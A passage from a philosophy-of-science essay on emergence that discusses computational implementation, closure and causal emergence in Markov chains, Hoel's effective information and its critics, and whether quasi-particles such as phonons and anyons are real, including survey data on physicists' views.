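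One of them, Hilary Putnam, had earlier defended explanations that ignore what things are made of. In 1975 he wrote that geometry, not quantum mechanics, explains why a square peg will not go into a round hole. But in 1988 he argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states. On this argument, a rock that sits in the sun for seven minutes implements a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because its temperature and the positions of its atoms keep changing. If we number its conditions in the seven minutes 1 to 7, we can define A as being in condition 1, 3, 5 or 7, and B as being in condition 2, 4 or 6. The rock then alternates between A and B, as the machine does. The same method works for any other sequence of states.

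John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its many molecules has the same structure as the program. If Putnam and Searle are right, "nature implements this abstraction" is true of nearly every object and nearly every abstraction, so Abbott's conclusion no longer distinguishes ice from a puddle.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock happened to do. An object implements a machine only if it *would* also have followed the machine's rules from a different starting state or with a different input. Chalmers found that this requirement is not quite enough, because a rock with a reliable clock and a dial that records its starting state can meet it for any automaton that takes no input. So he added that the parts of the abstract machine must correspond to separate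 parts of the object, and that every combination of their states must lead to the right next state. A ten-by-ten Life grid has 2¹⁰⁰ such combinations, or about 10³⁰. A computer running Life gets them all right because it applies the same rule to each cell, but we have no reason to think that a wall would get them all right. Chalmers accepted that most objects implement some very simple machines, but this does not undermine his argument.

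His requirement also supports Abbott. The theory of a lattice predicts how a piece of ice would respond to many pushes that nobody has given it, and within limits the ice would respond that way, while a puddle would not. The Turing machine made of gliders also meets the requirement, because if someone changed the symbols on its tape before starting it, it would calculate correctly with the new symbols.

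But the requirement does not always single out one description. Consider an electronic component whose output voltage is high when both its inputs are high and low otherwise. If high stands for "true", the component computes AND. If low stands for "true", it computes OR, because the output is low whenever at least one input is low. The component responds correctly to every input under both readings. Patterns raise a similar problem. The philosopher McAllister argues that the criteria of Dennett and of Ladyman and Ross do not pick out a privileged set of patterns, so if any pattern in the data is real, all of them are. Tyler Millhouse proposes a way to rank them. According to Geometry Matters, he holds that a pattern is less real the more complicated an interpretation one needs to find it. The WordStar pattern in Searle's wall would rank very low, since the interpretation would have to contain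 most of the program.

Alexander Lerchner has recently argued that computation always depends on someone who decides which physical states stand for which symbols. According to Bishop and Nasuto's *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), he considers it a mistake to treat a computational description as part of the physical process it describes. Bishop and Nasuto agree, and add that even if we tie a computation to the parts of a real mechanism, someone must still choose where the system ends and which differences between its states matter.

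The AND and OR example suggests that Lerchner is right about symbols, which is a problem for Abbott's use of Turing machines as the model for everything else. It is less of a problem for solids, because the theory of a lattice has no symbols in it. A physicist chooses whether to describe ice by its rigidity or by the position of each molecule, but a rigid sheet of ice will transmit a push from one end to the other either way.

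## Numerical measures of a level's independence

A physicist can predict how a sheet of ice will transmit a push without knowing where any of its molecules are. Researchers in information theory and neuroscience have tried to quantify this kind of independence. They compare predictions of a level's future based only on its own variables with predictions that also use lower-level details. If the details do not improve the predictions, the level is *closed*.

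A system with four states can show how these measures work. At each tick of a clock, a system in state 1, 2 or 3 moves to one of those three states, possibly the same one, with probability 1/3 for each. A system in state 4 always stays there. This is a *Markov chain*, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Suppose we call states 1, 2 and 3 "A" and state 4 "B". Replacing a detailed description with a cruder one is called *coarse-graining*. The cruder description has its own exact law, that A stays A and B stays B. Knowing whether the system is in state 1, 2 or 3 does not improve the forecast that it will stay in A at the next tick.

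### When a grouping is closed

A Markov chain is *lumpable* under a given grouping of its states if all the states in a group have the same chance of moving into any given other group. The four-state chain is lumpable because states 1, 2 and 3 all have no chance of moving to B. The states in a group can differ in other ways. For example, the chain would still be lumpable if state 1 always moved to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1.

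Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, extend this idea to processes with memory. They call a coarse-graining *informationally closed* if the full microscopic history gives no better forecast of the groups than the groups' own history does. To define *causal closure*, they put two microscopic histories in the same class if both give the same forecast for the groups, then sort histories that record only the groups in the same way. The coarse-graining is causally closed if the two sortings make the same distinctions, because every microscopic difference that matters to the groups' future is then already visible in the groups. For the four-state chain, both sortings give two classes, A and B.

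A coarse-graining is *computationally closed* if its group-level classes can be formed by merging the classes one gets by forecasting the whole microscopic future. Rosas and colleagues treat the classes as the internal states of a simple machine. The merged classes make up a smaller machine that runs on the larger one, much as software runs on hardware. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the exact condition of the transistors.

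Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. If the groups depend only on the present microscopic state, either one also implies computational closure. Computational closure does not imply the other two, as another four-state chain shows. States 1 and 3 each move to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 each move to 3 or 4 with equal probability. States 1 and 2 are grouped as "heads" and 3 and 4 as "tails", and the chain starts in a random state. Someone who sees only heads and tails sees a series of fair coin tosses, which a machine with one internal state can produce. Merging all the states of any machine gives a one-state machine, so the grouping is computationally closed. But someone who knows the exact state can predict the next toss with certainty, so the grouping is not informationally closed.

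Lumpability normally guarantees informational closure, but a grouping can be closed without being lumpable. If a system cycles through states 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order, and we pair 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, the groups repeat in the order A, A, B, B. The last two groups determine the next one, so the grouping is closed because knowing the exact state doesn't improve the prediction. It isn't lumpable, because the present group alone doesn't determine the next one.

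The same definitions apply to simple physics models such as the Ehrenfest model, which describes a gas of *n* molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule is picked at random and moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. If the left chamber holds *z* molecules, that number falls by one with probability *qz/n* and rises by one with probability *q(n − z)/n*. These probabilities depend on how many molecules are in each chamber but not on which ones, so the number is closed.

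But exact closure is uncommon. Rosas and colleagues say that lumpability "is the exception and not the rule". They show that the energy of a collection of small magnets is closed, but they assume that swapping any two magnets leaves the energy unchanged. That assumption holds if every magnet interacts equally with every other, but not if each interacts only with its neighbours, as in more realistic models.

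Closure can also be trivial. Pure noise is closed, because no information at any level helps to predict it. So is a description that uses the same word for every state. A less obvious case is the cellular automaton known as rule 150, a row of cells joined into a ring. A cell is alive at the next step if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are alive now. Each live cell therefore counts towards three cells in the next row, and because three is odd, the total number of live cells stays odd or stays even forever. This property, the *parity* of the row, is perfectly closed because its present value determines its next one, which is not true of Abbott's count of live cells in prime-numbered columns. Yet few people would put parity on a par with a glider, let alone with the rigidity of ice.

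Rosas and colleagues deal with noise by treating a level as trivial if its machine has only one internal state. Parity in rule 150 is not trivial by this standard, because it preserves one bit of information about the starting row. They also treat two levels as equivalent if they have the same machine. By that standard, A and B are not a new level, because states 1, 2 and 3 have identical futures and so the most compact machine for the full chain already has two internal states.

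Causal closure also depends on which variables the researchers have observed. If they have missed some, Rosas and colleagues say, closure means only that the groups give the best available predictions, and does not guarantee what would happen if someone intervened. A closed level also still depends on its substrate, because the microscopic probabilities determine which groupings are closed.

### A small leak

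Suppose state 3 now moves to state 4 with probability 0.1, and to each of states 1, 2 and 3 with probability 0.3. States 1, 2 and 4 behave as before. The chance of going from A to B is 0.1 from state 3 but zero from states 1 and 2, so it depends on which state within A the system is in, and the cruder description leaves that out.

The cruder description is still useful. If the system is equally likely to be in any of the three states, its chance of leaving A is 1/30. If it stays in A, it is again equally likely to be in any of the three, because each leads equally often to 1, 2 and 3. Someone who sees only the groups can therefore use 1/30 at every step in A, and past data about the groups will not improve on it. Mathematicians call the chain *weakly lumpable*, meaning that the groups follow a Markov chain of their own for at least one choice of starting probabilities.

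Knowing the exact state improves the forecast. One can measure the improvement in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Someone who knows only that the system is in A has 0.21 bits of uncertainty about whether it will leave at the next step. Knowing the exact state reduces this by about 0.05 bits on average, or roughly a quarter. This reduction measures how far the grouping falls short of closure. The advantage is short-lived, because after one more step a system still in A has the same prospects whichever state it started in. On average, a system in state 3 leaves A after 28 steps, and a system in state 1 or 2 leaves after 31. Someone who does not know the state would expect 30.

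### Effective information

In a closed system, the groups predict their own future as well as the details do. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has made a bolder claim, that a cruder description can do better than the details. He, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced this idea in 2013 and called it *causal emergence*. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures it by imagining a randomized experiment. The experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and records the state that follows. *Effective information* (EI) is the number of bits by which knowing the setting reduces the uncertainty about the result:

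EI = H(result) − H(result, given the setting),

where H is the average uncertainty in bits.

In the original four-state chain, without the leak, all four results are equally likely, so H(result) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Three quarters of the time, the setting is state 1, 2 or 3. Three results are then equally likely, and the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If the setting is state 4, there is no uncertainty. The average uncertainty is ¾ × 1.585 = 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

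For the two groups, the experimenter sets the system to A half the time and to B half the time. The results are equally likely, so H(result) is 1 bit, and the setting determines the result completely. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, more than for the four states.

Hoel explains the gain by treating effective information as the product of *size*, the logarithm of the number of states, and *effectiveness*, which is high if each state leads reliably to a result that few other states lead to. Going from four states to two reduces the size from 2 to 1 but raises the effectiveness from 0.41 to 1. The gain is larger in bigger systems of the same kind. With seven wandering states and one fixed state, the detailed score is about 0.54 bits, and it approaches zero as the number of wandering states increases, while the score for the groups stays at 1 bit. The gain can also occur without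 randomness. Hoel describes a deterministic network of six logic gates in which many states lead to the same next state, and grouping the gates raises its score from 2.43 bits to 3.

Some scientists thought this showed that higher-level causes are the real ones. Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) quotes the information theorist Simon DeDeo, who said that states such as beliefs are "not just shorthand for the real causes" and that a finer description would miss those causes.

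### Whether the gain comes from the system or the experiment

The article also quoted a sceptic, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who then read Hoel's paper and wrote a longer reply, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. He argues that the gain is a "normalization issue". The two experiments set the system to A with different frequencies. Setting the four states equally often puts the system in A three quarters of the time, while setting the two groups equally often puts it there half the time. If the experimenter instead sets states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, H(result) is 1.79 bits and the uncertainty left once the setting is known is 0.79 bits, so the four states also give 1 bit.

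| How often the experimenter sets A and B | Score for the four states | Score for the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| A three quarters of the time, B one quarter | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| A half the time, B half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The comparison within each row is fair, and neither row shows a gain. Hoel instead compares the 0.81 bits in the top row with the 1 bit in the bottom row. Aaronson adds that if the two distributions match, the exact state always gives at least as much predictive power as the group, because one can work out the group from the state but not the reverse.

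Hoel replied in *A primer on causal emergence* that each level needs its own experiment. To find out whether a light switch controls a lamp, one would flip the switch up and down equally often. If Aaronson were right, Hoel says, one would first have to count the microscopic arrangements corresponding to each position.

This is a good reason to set the switch positions equally often when studying the switch, but a weaker reason to compare the result with an experiment that sets the microscopic states equally often, because the experimenter could have chosen other frequencies for those too. Hoel's own comparison with Claude Shannon's theory of communication supports Aaronson. Shannon defined the capacity of a channel as the most information it can carry for any choice of inputs. The four-state chain has a capacity of 1 bit. Grouping its states suggests a choice of inputs that reaches this capacity,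 but the chain has the same capacity without the grouping.

In his reply to Aaronson, Hoel also accepts supervenience and admits that nobody has proved that effective information is the one correct measure of causal strength.

In 2022 Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee published a different criticism, that interventions on Hoel's groups can be ambiguous. In the leaky chain, "set the system to A" could mean setting it to state 1, 2 or 3, and the chance of reaching B depends on which. Hoel's method averages over the three. The groups then score 0.89 bits and the four states 0.73, so there still seems to be a gain. But the groups would also score 0.89 if states 1, 2 and 3 each leaked to B with probability 1/30, which would make the grouping exactly closed. The score therefore does not distinguish a closed grouping from one that depends on a hidden state. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*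 (2026) says that maximizing effective information does not account for how much the chosen grouping damages closure. It adds that later researchers have changed the method to require that the groups also predict the microscopic states to a given accuracy.

### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, concedes that the original theory could detect emergence only by assuming that all states are set equally often, and says it should not have relied on this. His new measure starts from whether a cause is *sufficient*, meaning that it reliably produces its effect, and *necessary*, meaning that the effect would not occur without it. In the version based on information, the score is the earlier theory's effectiveness term without its size term. Hoel still recommends setting all states equally often but says gains also appear with other choices.

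In the four-state chain, the new measure shows a gain even in the comparison that Aaronson considers fair. If A and B each occur half the time at both levels, the four states score 0.5 and the two groups score 1. If A occurs three quarters of the time at both levels, the scores are 0.41 and 0.81.

The cruder description scores twice as high because it has fewer states. Both descriptions carry the same effective information, but effectiveness is that information divided by the most that a description with that many states could carry, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two. Someone who knows that the system is in state 1 can't be sure of its next state, but can predict its next group just as well as someone who knows only that it is in group A.

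Hoel would say that this is about prediction, and that causation is different. He gives the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. One could predict the reading from the positions and speeds of all the particles in the room, but that exact arrangement was not necessary for it, because countless others would have given the same reading. The temperature *was* necessary. This is a good reason to mention the temperature and not the particles when explaining the reading. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, thinks that Hoel's original measure supports only this sort of conclusion. It finds the description that is most informative for predicting and intervening, which Dewhurst compares to finding one of Dennett's real patterns, but it does not find new causal powers, because "nothing has changed other than our way of describing the system". The same seems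 true of the revised measure. (Whether higher-level causes compete with lower-level ones is a further question.)

Hoel also thinks that closure is not enough for causal emergence. If each of the four states in the example always led back to itself, grouping 1, 2 and 3 would still give a closed system, but the four-state description would already have the maximum score of 1, so the grouping would add nothing. Conversely, the leaky chain shows a gain without exact closure. In his 2025 paper, Hoel therefore checks each grouping against the microscopic chain and discards any that would lead to different behaviour over the next five steps.

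Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, drop this check, which they say made no significant difference to their results. They look at every possible grouping of a system's states (15 for four states, 4,140 for eight). They count a grouping as contributing to the system's workings if it scores higher than every more detailed grouping beneath it. In the four-state chain, combining any two of states 1, 2 and 3 while keeping the third separate raises the score from 0.41 to 0.58, so each of these three groupings counts as a contributing level. It is hard to see what these extra levels contribute, because they separate states that behave identically.

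Jansma and Hoel say that earlier mathematical criticisms do not apply to the new theory. This is fair for the criticism about relying on equally frequent settings, but the scores still depend heavily on how one lists the microscopic states. The gain also disappears if each state leads to exactly one state and no two states lead to the same one. The laws of classical mechanics work like this for an isolated system, and so does the basic equation of quantum mechanics. Hoel acknowledges this but answers that nearly all scientific models contain some uncertainty, and that a model of the entire universe would leave nobody outside it to intervene. But if the uncertainty comes from what a model leaves out, the score is partly a fact about the model. Jansma and Hoel also assume that all the probabilities are known, and their largest example has only 40 states, whereas an iron bar contains more than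 10²³ atoms.

### Mercury's orbit and other leaks

McKenzie calls a level of nature well defined if it is closed, and says the boundaries between levels are sometimes not well defined. Planetary motion is one of the most nearly closed levels we know. With Newton's theory of gravity, we can predict where the planets will go from their masses, positions and velocities, almost always without considering what they are made of.

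Its most famous failure is Mercury. The long axis of Mercury's orbit slowly turns, by about 575 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets explains all but 43 of these. Urbain Le Verrier, who had successfully predicted the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, found the discrepancy in 1859 and suggested that there was unseen matter near the Sun. Nobody found enough of it. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity adds a turn of

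6πGM / c²a(1 − e²)

radians per orbit, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how elongated it is. For Mercury this is about a tenth of an arcsecond. Mercury goes round the Sun 415 times in a century, which gives the missing 43.

This failure differs somewhat from the leak from state 3. Le Verrier thought that Newton's law was right and that a variable was missing. Einstein changed the law, but his formula contains only the Sun's mass, the orbit's size and shape, and two constants of nature. We still don't need to know anything about the rocks inside Mercury. The level was closed to this accuracy all along, and Newton's theory of it was slightly wrong.

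Asteroids provide a better example of a leak. Sunlight warms an asteroid's surface, and the heat it radiates gives the asteroid a tiny push in a direction that depends on its spin. This push shrinks the orbit of the asteroid Bennu by about 284 metres a year. Two asteroids with the same mass, position and velocity can therefore drift apart because their spins and surface materials differ, just as two systems in A can have different prospects because one is in state 2 and the other in state 3.

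None of this is a reason to think orbits are less real than rocks. Newton's theory gets Mercury's orbit wrong by about a hundredth of a degree per century, which is accurate enough for many purposes but not for others. Similarly, the two-state description of the four-state chain with a leak is off by at most two steps in thirty in predicting how long a system will stay in A. If a level had to be perfectly closed to be real, most of the things scientists study would not be real, and perhaps planets would not be either. Laughlin emphasizes exact laws, but a level can be as real as what it is made of without having them.

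A large leak would make A less useful as a description of anything lasting. If state 3 always led straight to B, a system would stay in A for only three steps on average. It would still be true that the system was in A during those steps.

Closure therefore measures how well one can predict a level without looking below it, given a particular model of what lies below. It makes Laughlin's claim of independence more precise, but it does not show whether something is fundamental. A system is in A only because it is in state 1, 2 or 3, however well A and B predict their own future. Closure also does not show whether something exists. A grain of pollen jittering in water is a more obvious example of a real thing than the parity of the live cells in rule 150, but the parity is perfectly closed and the grain's position is not, since one could predict the grain's next movement far better by knowing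 where the surrounding molecules were.

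## Quasi-particles: manipulation in the laboratory and surveys of physicists

Quasi-particles, the collective excitations of a material that behave like particles, are a hard case, unlike pollen grains, whose existence nobody doubts. Laughlin and Pines say that quasi-particles are particles "in exactly the same sense" as electrons. If so, anyone who calls the electron real and the quasi-particle unreal needs a reason.

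### What quasi-particles share with electrons

In *Emergent Quasiparticles*, Guay and Sartenaer (2017) quote Laughlin and Pines's full list of the shared properties. Besides momentum, energy and scattering, it includes spin, charge and *statistics*, which determine whether several particles can share one quantum state. Some quasi-particles lack some of these properties, as some elementary particles do. For example, neither phonons nor photons have charge.

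Physicists detect phonons by firing neutrons at a crystal. A neutron that creates a phonon comes out slower and in a different direction, and physicists calculate the phonon's energy and momentum from these changes. In the 1950s Bertram Brockhouse and others used this method to measure how a phonon's frequency depends on its wavelength. For simple crystals, the measured curve looks much like the sine curve for a row of masses connected by springs.

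A phonon's momentum, though, is definite only up to multiples of h/a, unlike a free electron's. In that row, mass number n moves as cos(kna − ωt). Increasing k by 2π/a adds 2πn to the angle, which leaves the motion unchanged because n is a whole number. The crystal as a whole takes up any difference in momentum. "Exactly" is therefore a little too strong for phonons.

The more obvious difference is that a quasi-particle cannot leave its material. In Live Science's *Are quasiparticles real?*, the physicist Douglas Natelson compares it to the wave that fans make in a football stadium, which has a position and a speed but exists only where there are fans. Most quasi-particles also decay. Neither feature makes something unreal by the usual standards of particle physics. A free neutron lasts about fifteen minutes, and nobody has ever removed a single quark from a proton.

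Protons consist of quarks, whereas atoms do not consist of phonons. *Reality emerges* (Flicker, 2026) contrasts the phonon, which is a pattern in the vibration of atoms, with the photon, which is not made of anything else as far as physicists know. Flicker, a physicist, still thinks a thing can be fundamental at its own level of description. McKenzie told Live Science that quasi-particles are "for all intents and purposes, just as real as particles", because physicists can detect and manipulate them.

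### Hacking's criterion

The idea that manipulation shows something to be real comes from the philosopher Ian Hacking. In his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, he describes a visit to a Stanford experiment in which physicists were looking for free quarks on a cold niobium ball. A free quark would give the ball a charge of e/3, the same fraction as in the ν = 1/3 Hall state. To adjust the ball's charge, the experimenters sprayed it with electrons or with positrons, their positively charged counterparts. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them, then they are real".

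Hacking wanted to believe in electrons without believing any particular theory of them. Theories of the electron have changed a great deal, and he did not think that a theory's success in explaining things was a good reason to believe in what it describes. He thought that using electrons to change something else was a better reason. Ruyant explains in *Extracting Ontological Commitments From Experimental Practice* that this works if the word "electron" refers to whatever causes the effects in the laboratory, however wrong the theories turn out to be. Experimenters then need only what Hacking called "home truths", the low-level working knowledge that goes into building the apparatus.

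Hacking was reluctant to accept gravitational lenses, masses in space that bend the light of objects behind them, as real because nobody can use one to do anything. The philosopher Dudley Shapere thought this showed that Hacking's criterion was too strict. *What is Hacking’s argument for entity realism?* (2016) distinguishes five readings of his case for the criterion, including one on which it isn't an argument at all. *Making the unreal real* mentions later attempts to add conditions, such as being observable and countable. Quasi-particles meet the counting condition fairly well, since the interference experiments at Purdue registered a change of one in their number.

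### Gelfert's objection

Gelfert (2003), in *Manipulative success and the unreal*, argues that the criterion is too generous because quasi-particles meet it but are not real. The main example is the transistor. In 1947 John Bardeen and Walter Brattain were trying to control the current through a semiconductor. When they accidentally put a contact in the wrong place, the device finally amplified a signal, but only when the voltage was the reverse of what they had planned. It behaved as if they were injecting positive particles instead of electrons.

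Physicists call these positive particles *holes*. A hole is an empty place among the electrons of a solid. When a neighbouring electron moves into it, the hole moves the other way. The hole seems to carry positive charge because the electrons there no longer fully cancel the charge of the lattice's positive ions. Gelfert compares holes to bubbles in a sea of electrons.

Magnons are stranger because each one involves every spin in a magnet. If N electron spins all point the same way, turning one over would reduce the magnetization by one unit. A magnon reduces it by the same amount, but every spin tilts slightly and contributes 1/N of the change. Gelfert also describes laboratory work that qualifies quasi-particles as real by Hacking's standard. Experimenters have injected quasi-particles with a chosen spin from one film into another, used spin-polarized currents to reverse tiny magnetic regions,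 and designed a transistor that would run entirely on quasi-particles.

Gelfert nevertheless calls quasi-particles "illusions". One of the home truths of any semiconductor laboratory is that a solid contains only atoms and electrons. Hacking cannot reject this truth, because experimenters rely on such knowledge to judge whether they have manipulated anything. He also cannot easily explain quasi-particles away, because doing so requires the kind of theory he wanted to do without.

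The argument depends on three statements that cannot all be true:

- Whatever people can use to affect other things exists.
- Physicists use quasi-particles to affect other things.
- Quasi-particles do not exist, because a solid contains only atoms and electrons.

Gelfert gives up Hacking's criterion. Someone who wanted to save it could deny that physicists really use quasi-particles, arguing that the electrons produce all the effects. Gelfert is sympathetic to this argument and says that the causal properties an experimenter exploits belong to the electrons collectively. The other philosophers in this debate reject the claim that quasi-particles do not exist.

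That statement is the weakest of the three. A wall may contain only bricks and mortar, but it doesn't follow that there is no wall. Guay and Sartenaer say that Gelfert refuses to count anything derivative or composite as real, which is not quite fair, since he accepts atoms and strands of DNA. His further reason for rejecting quasi-particles is that they lack "determinate identity conditions". An atom consists of a certain nucleus and certain electrons, but no smaller set of electrons within the sample makes up a given magnon. It depends on the whole collection of about 10²³, which also supports all the other quasi-particles in the sample. So Gelfert thinks that when experimenters say "this magnon", they aren't referring to a definite object.

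Electrons also have trouble meeting Gelfert's standard, which requires that we can pick out the same thing again over time. In a metal, quantum mechanics provides no fact about which electron is which, and Guay and Sartenaer note that since Schrödinger the usual view has been that quantum particles are not individuals. Sailors believe in ocean waves even though a wave passes through different water from one moment to the next.

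It is also hard to treat the electrons in a semiconductor as real and the holes as only a manner of speaking. An electron moving through the crystal is inseparable from its effects on its surroundings, and Live Science lists the combination as a quasi-particle in its own right. This is why it can respond to forces as if its mass were different. The Hall effect shows how alike electrons and holes are. For a given current, a magnetic field pushes the moving charges towards the same edge of a strip whether they are positive or negative, so the voltage across the strip reveals their sign. In silicon with a little boron added, the sign is positive. The forces that the lattice exerts on electrons can explain this, but the idea of an electron simply stepping into a gap is not enough.

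### Share prices and tigers

Brigitte Falkenburg, a philosopher of physics, accepts that quasi-particles are collective effects but denies that this makes them unreal. McKenzie quotes the key passage from her 2007 book *Particle Metaphysics* in the blog post *Are quasi-particles real?* (2010). Falkenburg compares a quasi-particle to the price of a share. The price results from the behaviour of all investors, a speculator can manipulate it by buying or selling, and a sudden fall can wreck an economy. Nobody concludes that share prices don't exist, and they are unlike Pegasus, who exists only in stories.

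Gelfert replied in the comments under the post that he did not much mind if people called quasi-particles real, and he agreed that they were "real enough" in the sense that one can manipulate them. But he argued that manipulation alone cannot settle whether they are real. He also thought the share-price example supported his view, because a share price is nothing more than what people will, on average, pay for the share.

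Comparing quasi-particles to share prices does not imply that they are illusions. An investor can agree that a share price is only what people will pay and still lose money when it falls. The comparison may even understate the reality of quasi-particles, because share prices depend on what people believe and would disappear if everyone stopped trading, while crystals carried sound long before anyone could hear it.

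Wallace (2011), in *Decoherence and Ontology*, defends the reality of quasi-particles by comparing the evidence for them with the evidence for ordinary particles. Physicists can create and destroy quasi-particles, scatter them off one another, detect them with neutrons and sometimes time their flight. Wallace says that "we have no more evidence than this" for particles that everyone accepts, and that it would therefore be absurd to believe in those particles but not in quasi-particles.

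A sceptic who accepts that the evidence for phonons and electrons is similar might still regard phonons as redundant, because physicists can describe everything a phonon does in terms of atoms, whereas they have no established account of electrons in terms of anything else. Wallace replies that one could, in principle, also predict a tiger's movements from its molecules, but a zoologist who did so would miss what explains them. Following Dennett, he counts a pattern as a real thing if theories that include it explain and predict well.

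This test has no sharp boundary. A quasi-particle must last long enough to behave like a particle, for instance to cross a sample, and there is no exact lifetime at which it stops qualifying. Wallace compares this to a mountain, which exists even though nobody can say exactly where it begins. (Wallace's larger aim is to defend the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which other branches of the universe are real patterns too. One can accept the argument about phonons without going that far, since nobody has scattered a neutron off another branch.)

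### Anyons

The quasi-particles of the fractional Hall effect are *anyons*, which are neither bosons nor fermions. An essay excerpted in (Roughly) Daily (2026) points out that no known elementary particle is an anyon, so these quasi-particles cannot be ordinary particles under another name.

When two identical particles change places, their joint quantum wave is multiplied by a factor e^(iθ). Changing places twice is equivalent to taking one particle round the other, and multiplies the wave by e^(2iθ). In three dimensions, one can lift that loop over the second particle and shrink it to a point, so the double exchange must leave the wave unchanged. Then θ is either 0, which makes the particles bosons, or π, which makes them fermions. On a flat sheet, one cannot shrink the loop without crossing the second particle, so θ can take other values. For the ν = 1/3 state it is π/3. A full circuit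 therefore shifts the wave by a third of a cycle, as experimenters at Purdue and Harvard found.

Guay and Sartenaer defend Laughlin's claim that emergence can create new particles by comparing the electrons before and after the Hall fluid forms. The theory that best describes the fluid has two spatial dimensions and contains a term that cannot appear in the three-dimensional theory. This term introduces anyons. So anyons, which were impossible under the laws governing the earlier state, become possible and then actual through an ordinary physical process. Guay and Sartenaer summarize this kind of emergence as "after is different".

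Guay and Sartenaer also deny that anyons are at a higher level than electrons. Physicists usually treat anyons as a collective effect of electrons, but Anthony Zee has pointed out that one can also model an electron in the fluid as several anyons bound together. If each can be a combination of the other, neither seems to be at the lower level. Guay and Sartenaer accept one important difference, that electrons can exist alone and anyons cannot. They therefore write in one place that anyons are "not on a par with electrons", but in their conclusion they call the two "ontologically on a par". They probably mean that both are particles at the same level, although anyons need special surroundings.

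The argument from Zee's model is less convincing outside the fluid. If the chip warms up, the anyons disappear and the electrons remain, so the anyons depend on the electrons much more than the electrons depend on them. Guay and Sartenaer are also unsure whether the change from three dimensions to two really happens or is an idealization. The layer of electrons has some thickness, but at low temperatures the electrons don't have enough energy to move up and down within it, which may make it flat enough for anyons. Still, experimenters have measured the shift of a third of a cycle, and it is hard to describe what they measured without mentioning anyons.

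### What physicists say exists

Philosophers on both sides sometimes appeal to what physicists believe. Henne, Tomczyk and Sperber surveyed physicists for *Physicists’ Views on Scientific Realism* (2024). Between July and November 2021, they emailed 2,645 addresses taken from papers in three physics journals and asked colleagues to pass the link on. They also reached philosophers of science through two mailing lists. After removing incomplete and unusable replies, they had answers from 384 physicists and 151 philosophers.

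Each person rated thirty statements on a slider from 0 ("This sounds completely wrong to me") to 100 ("This strikes me as exactly right"). Five of the statements bear most directly on electrons and phonons. The figures are average slider positions, not percentages of people.

| Statement | Physicists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Something in the world behaves like an electron | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| "Electrons exist" | 85.3 | 80.7 |
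| Electrons are at least as real as toenails and volcanoes | 80.4 | 69.0 |
| Electrons exist "out there", independently of theories | 78.0 | 68.6 |
| "Phonons exist" | 73.2 | 61.8 |

Physicists rated "Phonons exist" about 12 points below "Electrons exist", and philosophers rated it about 19 points below. General doubts about science do not explain the gap. Henne and colleagues sorted the physicists into five groups by how similarly they answered, and the gap appears in all five.

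| Group of physicists | Number | "Electrons exist" | "Phonons exist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard realists | 101 | 96.4 | 82.8 |
| Realists who value several perspectives | 79 | 95.0 | 84.8 |
| Moderate realists | 78 | 86.0 | 73.0 |
| Undecided or inconsistent | 65 | 83.2 | 73.1 |
| Instrumentalists, who see theories mainly as tools | 61 | 55.7 | 42.7 |

The average physicist therefore seems not to go quite as far as Laughlin and Pines, who put phonons and electrons on the same footing, but is much closer to believing in phonons than to regarding them as illusions. Handling particles in the laboratory makes little difference. Experimenters rated phonons at 73.6 and theorists rated them at 72.7, although Hacking had suggested that experimenters would believe more firmly in what they manipulate.

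The gap could have less interesting causes. The questionnaire did not explain what a phonon was, and people unfamiliar with the word might well have left the slider near the middle, which would help explain the philosophers' lower score. The statements came in a fixed order, with the one about phonons straight after six about electrons, so some people may have rated phonons by comparison with electrons. An average of 73 is also compatible with most people being fairly confident or with some being certain and others dismissive.

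"Exist" is ambiguous as well. Henne and colleagues warned participants that words such as "truth" and "reality" have many meanings and asked for their immediate reaction. In the undecided group, 23 of the 65 physicists agreed both that electrons exist independently of our theories and that it makes no sense to ask whether they do. Participants also chose to take part. Even if all 384 physicists had been recruited by email, they would be only about one in seven of those contacted, and they may have been unusually interested in philosophy.

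In an earlier poll, in 2001, the philosopher Robert Crease asked Physics World readers whether each item on a list was real, and received 534 replies. The list omitted phonons but included viscosity, which no single molecule has. Of those who replied, 66 per cent called viscosity real, compared with 84 per cent for electrons. These figures are shares of people, so they can't be compared directly with the slider scores. Crease's respondents were also volunteers, and many complained that the answer depended on what he meant. One thought kinetic energy was real when considering bullets and sledgehammers, but not when changing frames of reference.

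Surveys like these are evidence of how physicists use the words "real" and "exist". They can refute the claim that all physicists are realists, or that none are, but they cannot show that physicists use the words correctly. Henne and colleagues argue that a philosopher who rejects something nearly all physicists accept should at least explain why they are wrong. They apply this to "Electrons exist", but do not list "Phonons exist" among the points of consensus.

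Crease's results also suggest that physicists do not judge how real something is by how far down it is in the structure of matter. Of his readers, 93 per cent called stones real, but only 68 per cent called quarks real. He thought this might be because quarks never appear singly.

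## The argument that only the lowest level causes anything

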